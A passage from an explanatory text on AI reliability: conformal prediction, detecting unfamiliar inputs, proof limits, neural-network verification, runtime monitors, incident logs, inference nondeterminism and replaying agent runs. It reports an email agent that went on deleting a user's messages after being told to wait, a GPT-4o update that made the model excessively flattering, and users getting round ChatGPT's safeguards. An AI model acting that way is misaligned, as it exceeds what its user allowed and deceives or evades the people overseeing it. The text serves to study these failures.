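If the model gives "stop" 0.90, the set contains only "stop". If it gives "stop" 0.48, "go" 0.40 and "give way" 0.12, the set contains both "stop" and "go", and the operator can treat this as a warning.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new junction's score for the right answer together with the nine old scores. If the junctions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten scores is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the right answer whenever the new score is among the lowest eight, which has a chance of 8/10, or possibly higher if there are ties. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets.

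The 80% is an average over junctions and over possible choices of the nine. If 90% of junctions are in daylight, the sets could contain the right answer 88% of the time by day and 8% of the time at night, and still average 80%.

Suppose the car reaches the junction where red and green are both lit, and the model gives "go" 0.97 and "stop" 0.02. The score for "stop" is 0.98, over the threshold, so the set contains only "go" and there is no warning. If such a junction could not have been among the original nine, its rank among them need not be random. The model might make the same mistake at every such junction, and the sets would then always miss the right answer. If such junctions were just as rare when the operator collected the nine, the average guarantee still holds, but these failures count toward the permitted 20%.

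Operators can adjust for some changes by giving more weight to old scores from kinds of input that have become more common. This requires an estimate of how much more common they are, and it doesn't work for kinds that never occurred before. An agent's steps are not exchangeable, because each step depends on earlier ones, but an operator can apply the method to whole runs instead if the mix of tasks stays the same.

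### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee fails on unfamiliar inputs, which out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise. A typical detector measures how far the model's internal activity on a new input is from its activity on the training data, and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends 2022 results by Fang and colleagues on whether a detector can learn from familiar data to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Several theorems show that in some settings no learning method can succeed for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. One obstacle is that the same image can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, and any detector will sometimes be wrong about such an image.

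A detector can fail to learn which inputs are unfamiliar even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the training data contain 1, 2, 3 and 5. The number 4 may be a familiar input that is missing by chance, or it may be an input the detector should flag. The training data are the same in both cases, so whatever the detector does with 4 is wrong in one of them. More data would resolve this for ten numbers, but no dataset comes close to covering all possible images. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can remain unlearnable without overlap even under a less demanding definition of learning.

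A developer therefore has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs look like, for example that they lie at least a certain distance from familiar ones. Fang shows that detection is learnable under some conditions that may well hold in practice. But an assumption about distance can fail for the image of the junction with both lights on, because every part of it is familiar and only the combination is new.

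Unfamiliarity is also different from failure. A model may handle a new style of traffic light correctly and still fail on an ordinary one. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and a person who checks them all may soon stop looking carefully.

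### Acting on a warning

An operator who receives a warning can refuse the input, send it to a person, or switch to a simpler system. The choice depends on the costs. If a human check costs $5 and prevents a failure that would cost $200, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5/200, or 2.5%. The operator needs calibrated estimates to apply this rule. If an agent estimates a 2% chance of failure when the true chance is 10%, the operator will skip a $5 check that would prevent $20 in losses on average.

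Poorly calibrated estimates can still help an operator choose which cases to check. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that on many tasks, models are more accurate when they give a probability near 0% or 100%. An operator could accept those predictions and refer the rest to a person. This approach can fail badly with agents. In Kaddour and colleagues' results, automatically accepting all code rated 70% or higher would have let through 72% of the failed attempts after an ordinary review, and 45% after a review that searched for bugs. The ordinary review cost $0.23 per task, and the bug search cost $0.52.

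A warning during an agent's run may also come too late to save the work. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated stopping the half of the runs with the lowest estimated chance of success at 20,000 tokens and restarting them, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. In the largest collection, this reduced the share of tasks solved from 46% to 42%. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of the 224 set-ups they tried.

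A handover to a person works only if the warning leaves them enough time to notice it, understand the situation and act before harm occurs. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. If a passenger who is reading needs five seconds to take control, a warning 100 metres before a closed lane comes too late, and the car needs a way to slow down or pull over by itself. Stopping isn't always safe, for instance in a fast lane with traffic behind.

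Software can often add the time a person needs to intervene. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting emails while she ran to her computer, but a program that moves emails to a holding folder for a day before deleting them would give its user a day to react. An agent can also prepare a payment or a change to a live system and then wait for approval. The wait has to come before the first irreversible step and last long enough for the person to read what the agent has done so far.

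## Can mathematics prove in advance what a system will do?

Tests, forecasts and warnings all leave some chance of an unexpected failure. A mathematical proof could remove that chance because it covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved things about real networks, though mostly small networks and narrow properties. Some well-known arguments that such proofs are impossible for AI rule out less than people often suppose.

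### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as outputting "go" at some point.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever finish. Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard argument, which works like this for "go":

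1. Suppose someone has a checker that can tell whether any given program ever outputs "go".
2. Take any program M and any input w.
3. Write a new program that runs M on w, discards whatever M produces, and then outputs "go".
4. The new program outputs "go" if M finishes, and never does if M runs for ever.
5. The checker could therefore tell whether M finishes on w. Since no procedure can do this for every M and w, the checker can't exist.

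*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard of alignment. This result is about procedures that must work for every model, but a developer usually has one particular network, which does a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stops. A computer stores each input in a limited number of bits, so there are only finitely many inputs. In principle, a program could run the network on all of them and report the result.

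The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker that can only query the model may have to try almost all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

Rice's theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory. Developers can avoid the problem by setting limits, or by building the system so that the property follows from its design. Melo and colleagues recommend designs that always halt. The theorem also allows a checker that proves the property for some programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether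 a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, even when the machine is arbitrary.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do in a million steps is to work through all million steps.

This matters little for an image classifier, because a developer can run a copy of it on a given image in a fraction of a second. It matters more for an agent, because the developer would also have to simulate the agent's surroundings.

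Even an irreducible process may be predictable in outline. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some irreducible systems follow simpler rules at a larger scale, where the small details don't matter. Similarly, someone might know that an agent will open all of a thousand files without knowing the order.

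### Can people predict a more intelligent system?

Yampolskiy argues that people can't accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could, they could make the same decisions themselves and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

At most, this shows that no person can predict all of the system's decisions unaided. Even a weak chess player can predict every move of a deterministic chess engine by running a copy of it. The player doesn't get any better at chess by doing this, so predicting a decision doesn't require the intelligence to make it.

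Predicting a system's decisions is also often unnecessary. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win, but not which moves it would make. When a strong engine plays a beginner, a spectator can be almost certain of the result without being able to predict any of the moves. Yampolskiy discusses the term "Vingean uncertainty", which means having less confidence about a capable system's actions but more confidence about their outcome.

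The spectator's confidence depends on knowing the engine's goal, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. They also prevent the engine from doing any damage while trying to win. Yampolskiy points out that in the real world most routes to a goal have harmful side effects. A delivery system that always arrives on time may do so by speeding. Such side effects are a more serious problem than the proof by contradiction, because knowing the outcome doesn't rule out a harmful route.

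A developer needs a guarantee that covers all the actions a system could take, and such a guarantee can exist even if no one can predict which action the system will choose. If a chess program's interface rejects illegal moves, for example, the next move will be legal however clever the engine is. The unpredictability of individual actions therefore doesn't prove Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible.

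### A proof by hand

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement, called a specification. One simple method is to replace the input with a range and calculate the range of values each unit can take.

The two-unit network from earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Its formulas are h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, x − 3) and y = h1 − 4·h2. Suppose the specification is that y never falls below −1 when x is between 2 and 4.

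1. Since x is between 2 and 4, h1 is also between 2 and 4.
2. x − 3 is between −1 and 1, so h2 is between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible value of y is therefore 2 − 4 × 1 = −2, and the highest is 4 − 4 × 0 = 4.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. The lower bound combines h1 = 2, which requires x = 2, with h2 = 1, which requires x = 4. We can get tighter bounds by considering the inputs for which h2 is inactive separately from those for which it is active.

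| Inputs | State of h2 | Formula | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Inactive | y = x | 2 to 3 |
| 3 to 4 | Active | y = 12 − 3x | 0 to 3 |

So y never falls below 0, and the specification holds for every number between 2 and 4. Testing alone could not show this, because there are infinitely many such numbers. If the range extended to 5, the specification would be false, and a verifier could return the counterexample x = 5, where y is −3.

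### Verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Exact verification of a ReLU network with n units may require checking up to 2^n cases, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but all known methods for finding one or proving that none exists can take exponentially long in the worst case.

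The researchers' method, Reluplex, can often avoid the worst case because it considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. After it has done so for about 10% of the units, the ranges it calculates often determine the states of all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

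For 42 of the networks, the researchers proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For one network, they proved that it advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, which took over five hours. A different specification took four and a half days of computing for 41 networks and timed out on four others. Reluplex split about 1.5 million cases for those 41 networks, a tiny fraction of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

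The method also found a real error, an input for which one network gave advice inconsistent with the lookup table. Another failure turned out to be a problem with the specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers found that 35 networks violated this requirement, but later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

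These proofs are about the advice, so they don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates. It checks that the accumulated error stays small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### What verification tools can do now

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives a good idea of current progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the network met the specification in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in the other 1,182. The ACAS Xu problems are now a standard part of the competition, with a limit of about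 two minutes each.

| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class is right for every point in a box of numerical encodings |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets specifications such as those above |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
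| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same under tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if some or all pixel values change slightly |

The largest of these networks is over 10,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The sentence classifier works on encodings that a separate language model produces, and the proofs don't cover that model.

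The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted and which of those the competing teams voted for, so it isn't an estimate of how many practical questions a verifier can answer. Results for a network trained to make such proofs easier show more directly how much a proof can cover. The network classified 83.5% of small colour images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the answer was right and α,β-CROWN proved that it would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. The verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on 6.6% of its attempts.

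Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition. The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they already know. In the longer term, they want verifiers to write out their proofs so that other programs can check them.

### There is no formula for a pedestrian

Each of these proofs needs a specification in numbers. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. It would have to be a formula that determines from the pixel values of any image whether a person is in it. Nobody has such a formula, which is why developers train a network on examples instead. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau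 and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes certification experts from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists this difficulty among the main obstacles to certifying learned components.

Verifiers partly avoid the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled and proving that small changes to it don't affect the network's label. A single proof can cover an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same as the original. If the original shows a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian in a different coat or pushing a bicycle.

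Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is much easier to write down because it doesn't require defining a pedestrian. However, the proof needs a mathematical model of everything around the car. They admit that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic. If engineers allow for every conceivable movement of other vehicles, the verifier will report many collisions that could never happen.

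A general-purpose agent would require an even broader model. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that a proof about an agent's actions gives only limited assurance about their outcomes, because working out the outcomes from the actions would require a complete physical model of the world. People would also have to redo the proof whenever the software changes.

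### Putting a verified monitor around a network

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the network by adding a simple program that limits its output. Suppose a network chooses a car's speed, and a monitor makes sure that the car can always stop before the nearest object ahead. If the car takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, the distance it needs to stop from speed v is

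v·t + v²/(2a).

The monitor allows only speeds at which the stopping distance is no more than the distance to the object. For a stationary object 60 metres away, a reaction time of 1 second and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the highest speed allowed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If the network outputs 30 m/s, the monitor reduces it to 20 m/s. The monitor may be only a few lines long, so engineers can prove that it enforces the limit whatever the network computes.

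But the proof assumes that the numbers the monitor receives are right. If the car's detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres away and reports a clear road for 200 metres, the monitor will allow 40 m/s. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it will need 220 metres to stop from 20 m/s. In both cases, the car could hit someone even though the monitor worked as specified.

Engineers can reduce these risks by checking the assumptions while the car is running. A car that detects wheel slip, for instance, can use a lower braking rate in the formula. They can also combine different sensors. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that the failure rates of independent components multiply. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. But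 if thick fog blinds both sensors for one pedestrian in 10,000, both will miss a pedestrian at least 100 times as often.

Monitors are also much less useful when nobody can express the harm as a number. A monitor could easily stop an email agent from deleting more than ten messages an hour, but it couldn't detect whether one of those ten was a contract the user needed.

### Should developers have to guarantee safety?

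Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

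Their main reason is that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers later used better theory to reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for developing theory, but bridge engineers can measure loads and the strength of steel, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a chatbot's advice affects the people who read it.

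An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 1,000 and the system takes 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%, compared with 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well people know ε. Showing that ε is no more than one in a million by comparing the model with reality again takes about 3 million trials without an error.

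Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps even without a proof, because engineers can then check each assumption separately.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that some proposals of this kind require far more knowledge of biology and chemistry than anyone has now. Dalrymple and colleagues' short-term examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can specify the login rule exactly, and they can make the synthesiser reject every sequence on a fixed list. But to prove that an unlisted sequence is harmless, they would have to know what it does in a living body. The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace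 work on the safety of AI itself.

Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a more direct use of proofs. Researchers automatically extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the code, so a developer gets the guarantee by running the code instead of the network. This may not work for the language models whose arithmetic relies on hundreds of overlapping rules, since there may be no short program to extract. The speaker also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them is. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, so the comparison supports measured failure rates at least as much as proofs.

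AI may greatly reduce the human effort that verification takes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to automate much of the expert work, and some recent evidence supports this. Vibecheck, a verifier that two people built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. However, people would still have to work out what to specify, even if proofs became easier to produce.

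Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would rather arrange their simpler guards in several layers. A guard that relies on a trained model should have a simpler guard of its own, and the last layer should be conventional software that engineers can verify. They also warn that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements, because the components can interact in ways nobody anticipated.

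Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors and backup systems, so the two approaches might lead to quite similar self-driving cars. The approaches differ more over general-purpose AI, where a simple guard may not exist. Dalrymple and colleagues would try, perhaps with AI's help, to specify harm well enough to prove something about it. Bloomfield and Rushby would rely more on resilience (detecting failures and recovering from them), but they accept that this isn't enough where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

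## What records survive, and can a run be repeated?

If tests, warnings and guards fail to prevent a harmful run, someone has to find out what the system did. They can read the trace, which is the stored record of the run, or run the system again to see whether it does the same thing. But a trace often leaves out something that affected the run, and a second run may go differently even with the same model and input.

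### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the information needed to analyse an incident into three kinds: logs of everything that enters and leaves the model and the software around it, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The table applies these categories to Summer Yue's email agent, which deleted messages although she had told it to wait.

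| What an investigator needs | In the case of the email agent | Does it usually survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The text that the model received after the software compressed the mail | Often, but some logs hold only the original messages |
| Instructions | Yue's request and the standing instructions in the agent's software | The user's request usually does; a provider's hidden instructions may not be available |
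| Version of the weights | The exact model that ran that day | Usually a name, less often an exact version |
| Random seed and settings | The numbers that controlled any random choices | The settings often do, the seed less often |
| Results of tools | The mail program's reply to each command | Usually |
| Timestamps | When each deletion happened and when Yue's order to stop arrived | Nearly always |
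| State of the surroundings | The whole inbox before the run | Seldom, apart from what the agent looked at |

The exact input matters especially here, because only the compressed text would show whether the instruction to wait was still in it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that what an agent saw can be difficult to reconstruct, because the task, the agent's software and the model's provider may each supply part of the text. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that avoids this problem by saving the complete text before each call to the model, along with every tool call and file change.

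Logs seldom record an agent's surroundings fully. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log may consist of screenshots, which don't show whether the user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for them to store nothing except what the law requires. These limits protect privacy, but an operator who discovers a problem after six weeks may have only its own logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from people's accounts.

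A complete record can be too long for anyone to read. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation cited in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

### Flight recorders for robots

Investigators also need records of a machine's sensors and motors if it moves. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems, arguing that it would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident.

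*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) develops the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder can store sensor readings, camera images, the commanded and actual position of each motor, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

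The size of a recorder's memory determines how far back an investigator can look. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder, but as little as 30 seconds for the event data recorder in a car. A 30-second record can show how hard a driver braked before a crash, but not that a delivery robot took a wrong turn ten minutes earlier.

The draft standard also makes most fields optional, including the decision and the reason for it, so a recorder that stored only times and camera images would still comply. An investigator would know what was in front of the robot, but not how its software had classified it.

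### A log that failed unnoticed

A log can also stop working without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) describes one such failure. In November 2025, the company split a large service into smaller ones and set one configuration value incorrectly, which caused one of the new services to drop its audit-log events. These events record administrative changes on OpenAI's developer platform, such as who created an access key or added a user, but not what models wrote.

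An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers on February 19, 2026, and deployed a fix about two hours after opening an investigation. It could rebuild some of the missing entries from other databases, but not the field that identifies who made each change. For some types of event, it could recover only the latest change. A customer investigating a suspicious access key from January might therefore learn that someone had created it but not who, unless the customer had its own records.

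In such a log, a missing entry looks the same as a period when nothing happened. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of each type of event, and is adding a second place to store records of who made each change.

Someone may also edit a log after the event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes NovaFabric, an open-source agent recorder that can sign its records cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable. The signature doesn't prove that the recorder captured everything. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent keep working if recording fails, so an operator who needs a complete record has to watch for gaps.

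### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with a complete record, an investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly. One obstacle is that the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers determined by a seed. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same weights and prompt should give the same answer every time.

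In practice, they often don't, because computers round numbers as they add them:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

With exact arithmetic, both results would be 0.1. But a computer typically stores a number to about 16 significant digits, and 10^20 + 0.1 has 22, so the computer rounds the sum to 10^20, losing the 0.1. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so it isn't lost.

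A model's scores for possible tokens come from very long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the size of the batch affects the order. With only one request, the chip may split a row of numbers between two processors and then add the two partial sums. With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to add up whole rows.

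Suppose a token's score is the sum of 100 and seven copies of 0.4, and the computer rounds every result to three digits. A single processor that starts at 100 and adds the copies one at a time stays at 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If two processors add four numbers each, one gets 100 and the other gets 1.6, and their total of 101.6 rounds to 102. If a rival token has a score of 101, the model picks the rival when one processor computes the sum and the original token when two do.

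Real rounding errors are usually much smaller, so they change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. But each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt. A chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same set of requests. A user's trace doesn't show who else was using the server, so the user can't recreate that set.

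Factors other than batch size can change a model's answers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt by itself on an Nvidia H100 chip and got different answers until they switched off one software component. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) found that answers can also change with the hardware, the software and the numerical precision.

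### One thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

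Both versions are true, but a small difference can matter more when a model controls tools. Qi and colleagues report that, in tests, changing only the batch changed the tool command for two of 188 queries.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With software that does this, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower because the server can't always divide up the work in the fastest way. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software, and 42 seconds after an improvement.

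Developers have since reduced this slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports about 34% extra time in SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 62% in Thinking Machines Lab's improved version. But the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the workload. Zhao and colleagues found that the remedy could cut the work a server completes by up to 74%. *BlockLock* instead keeps the size and layout of the batch fixed and fills any gaps with padding. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this took only 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching.

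Some servers have a setting meant to make answers repeatable, but it doesn't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these settings in two server programs, SGLang and vLLM. With a Llama model, three of four configurations gave identical results throughout, but with a Gemma model all four produced mismatches. The researchers then built their own server and proved, under stated assumptions, that its results are repeatable. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang and vLLM in their ordinary modes.

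An operator has to be using such a method before anything goes wrong. An investigator who switches it on later will get the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the original one, because the original server may have added the numbers in a different order. Zhao and colleagues also don't promise identical answers across different chips or software versions.

### Repeating an agent's run

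An agent's run also depends on its tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new results, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter controls what the tools return. A recording of the old results isn't enough if the agent makes a call that it didn't make the first time.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs in which several agents worked together on web tasks, with the model at temperature zero. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when the researchers restarted a task from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there.

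The researchers restarted each task three times, and the failure recurred all three times in 41% of tasks. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring on each restart, independently of the others, this figure would be about 31%. Some failures are therefore probably very consistent, while others depend much more on chance.

A run can be difficult to repeat exactly even when the agent's recorded commands are executed again without the model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, did this for 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, including the random seed, 42 runs matched the record. When the researchers reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. In 22 of the 26 additional runs, only the printed text had differed before, and the apps' databases had ended up the same.

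The record of a run can omit details that affect what happens later. In one run, the agent had logged in 20 times, but the log showed only the first temporary login key. Liu and Lu made two replays that both matched the log and left identical databases. In each replay, they then logged out with the latest key and tried to use the first one. The first key still worked in one replay but not in the other, where every login had produced the same key.

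### Counting how often the behaviour recurs

Repeated runs can't establish exactly what happened the first time, but they can show how often the system behaves that way. If the behaviour occurs in k of n independent runs, the estimated rate is p = k/n, with a margin of error of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

at 95% confidence, as long as k is not too close to 0 or n.

Suppose investigators restore Yue's inbox and run the agent 40 times, and it deletes emails without permission in 12 of those runs. The estimated rate is 30%, give or take 14 percentage points, so the original deletions were probably not a rare event. If it deletes nothing in 100 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate. In that case, the original deletions may have been a rare event, or the investigators may have failed to recreate whatever caused them.

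The investigators have to restore the inbox before each run, or deletions in one run will affect the next. They also have to keep the other conditions close to the original, because the rate depends on them. In the Feynman experiment, the model wrote "New York City" in 0.8% of its answers, but this figure might differ on a busier server.

### When the model or its surroundings have changed

Investigators can estimate the original system's rate only if they still have the model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* warns that the model name in a request may not always refer to the same model, so its tool records both the name requested and the name the provider reports. For example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made it excessively flattering. Anyone who wants to repeat a conversation from that time needs to know which version of GPT-4o produced it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili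 notes that running a hosted model again is a new experiment, because hosted models change.

If the provider withdraws a hosted model, outsiders can't run it. The provider can still run it if it has kept the weights and compatible software, and operators of open-weight models can keep their own copies. A newer model is a poor substitute, because even models with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on unusual inputs.

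The run may also have changed the environment the agent worked in. Yue's inbox was smaller after the deletions, so running the agent on it again might not trigger the compression. Investigators would need a copy of the inbox from before the run. In other cases, the original conditions often can't be restored, for instance when an agent has used websites that have since changed or exchanged messages with people who now know about the incident.

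Physical surroundings are even harder to restore. After a car drives into a construction closure, for example, workers eventually remove the cones. Engineers can replay the recorded camera images to the car's software, but only until the software steers differently from the original run. After that, the recording shows the road from the wrong position, and engineers need a simulator to generate what the car would have seen.

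## Can anyone explain why the system did what it did?

Even a complete trace and an exact replay don't show why a system chose one action over another. A useful explanation lets an investigator predict what the system would have done in other circumstances. If an agent deleted a folder because it was old, it would have kept a new folder of the same size. Anyone who still has the model can test this by changing the folder's date and running the agent again.

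Explanations can come from software that scores how much each part of the input affected the output, from researchers who trace the computation inside the model, or from the model itself. Any of these can produce an explanation that sounds right but fails when tested.

### Sharing the credit between two features

Feature attribution tools score how much each feature of an input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel in an image, contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the most popular, adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. With n features, the score of feature i is

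φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],
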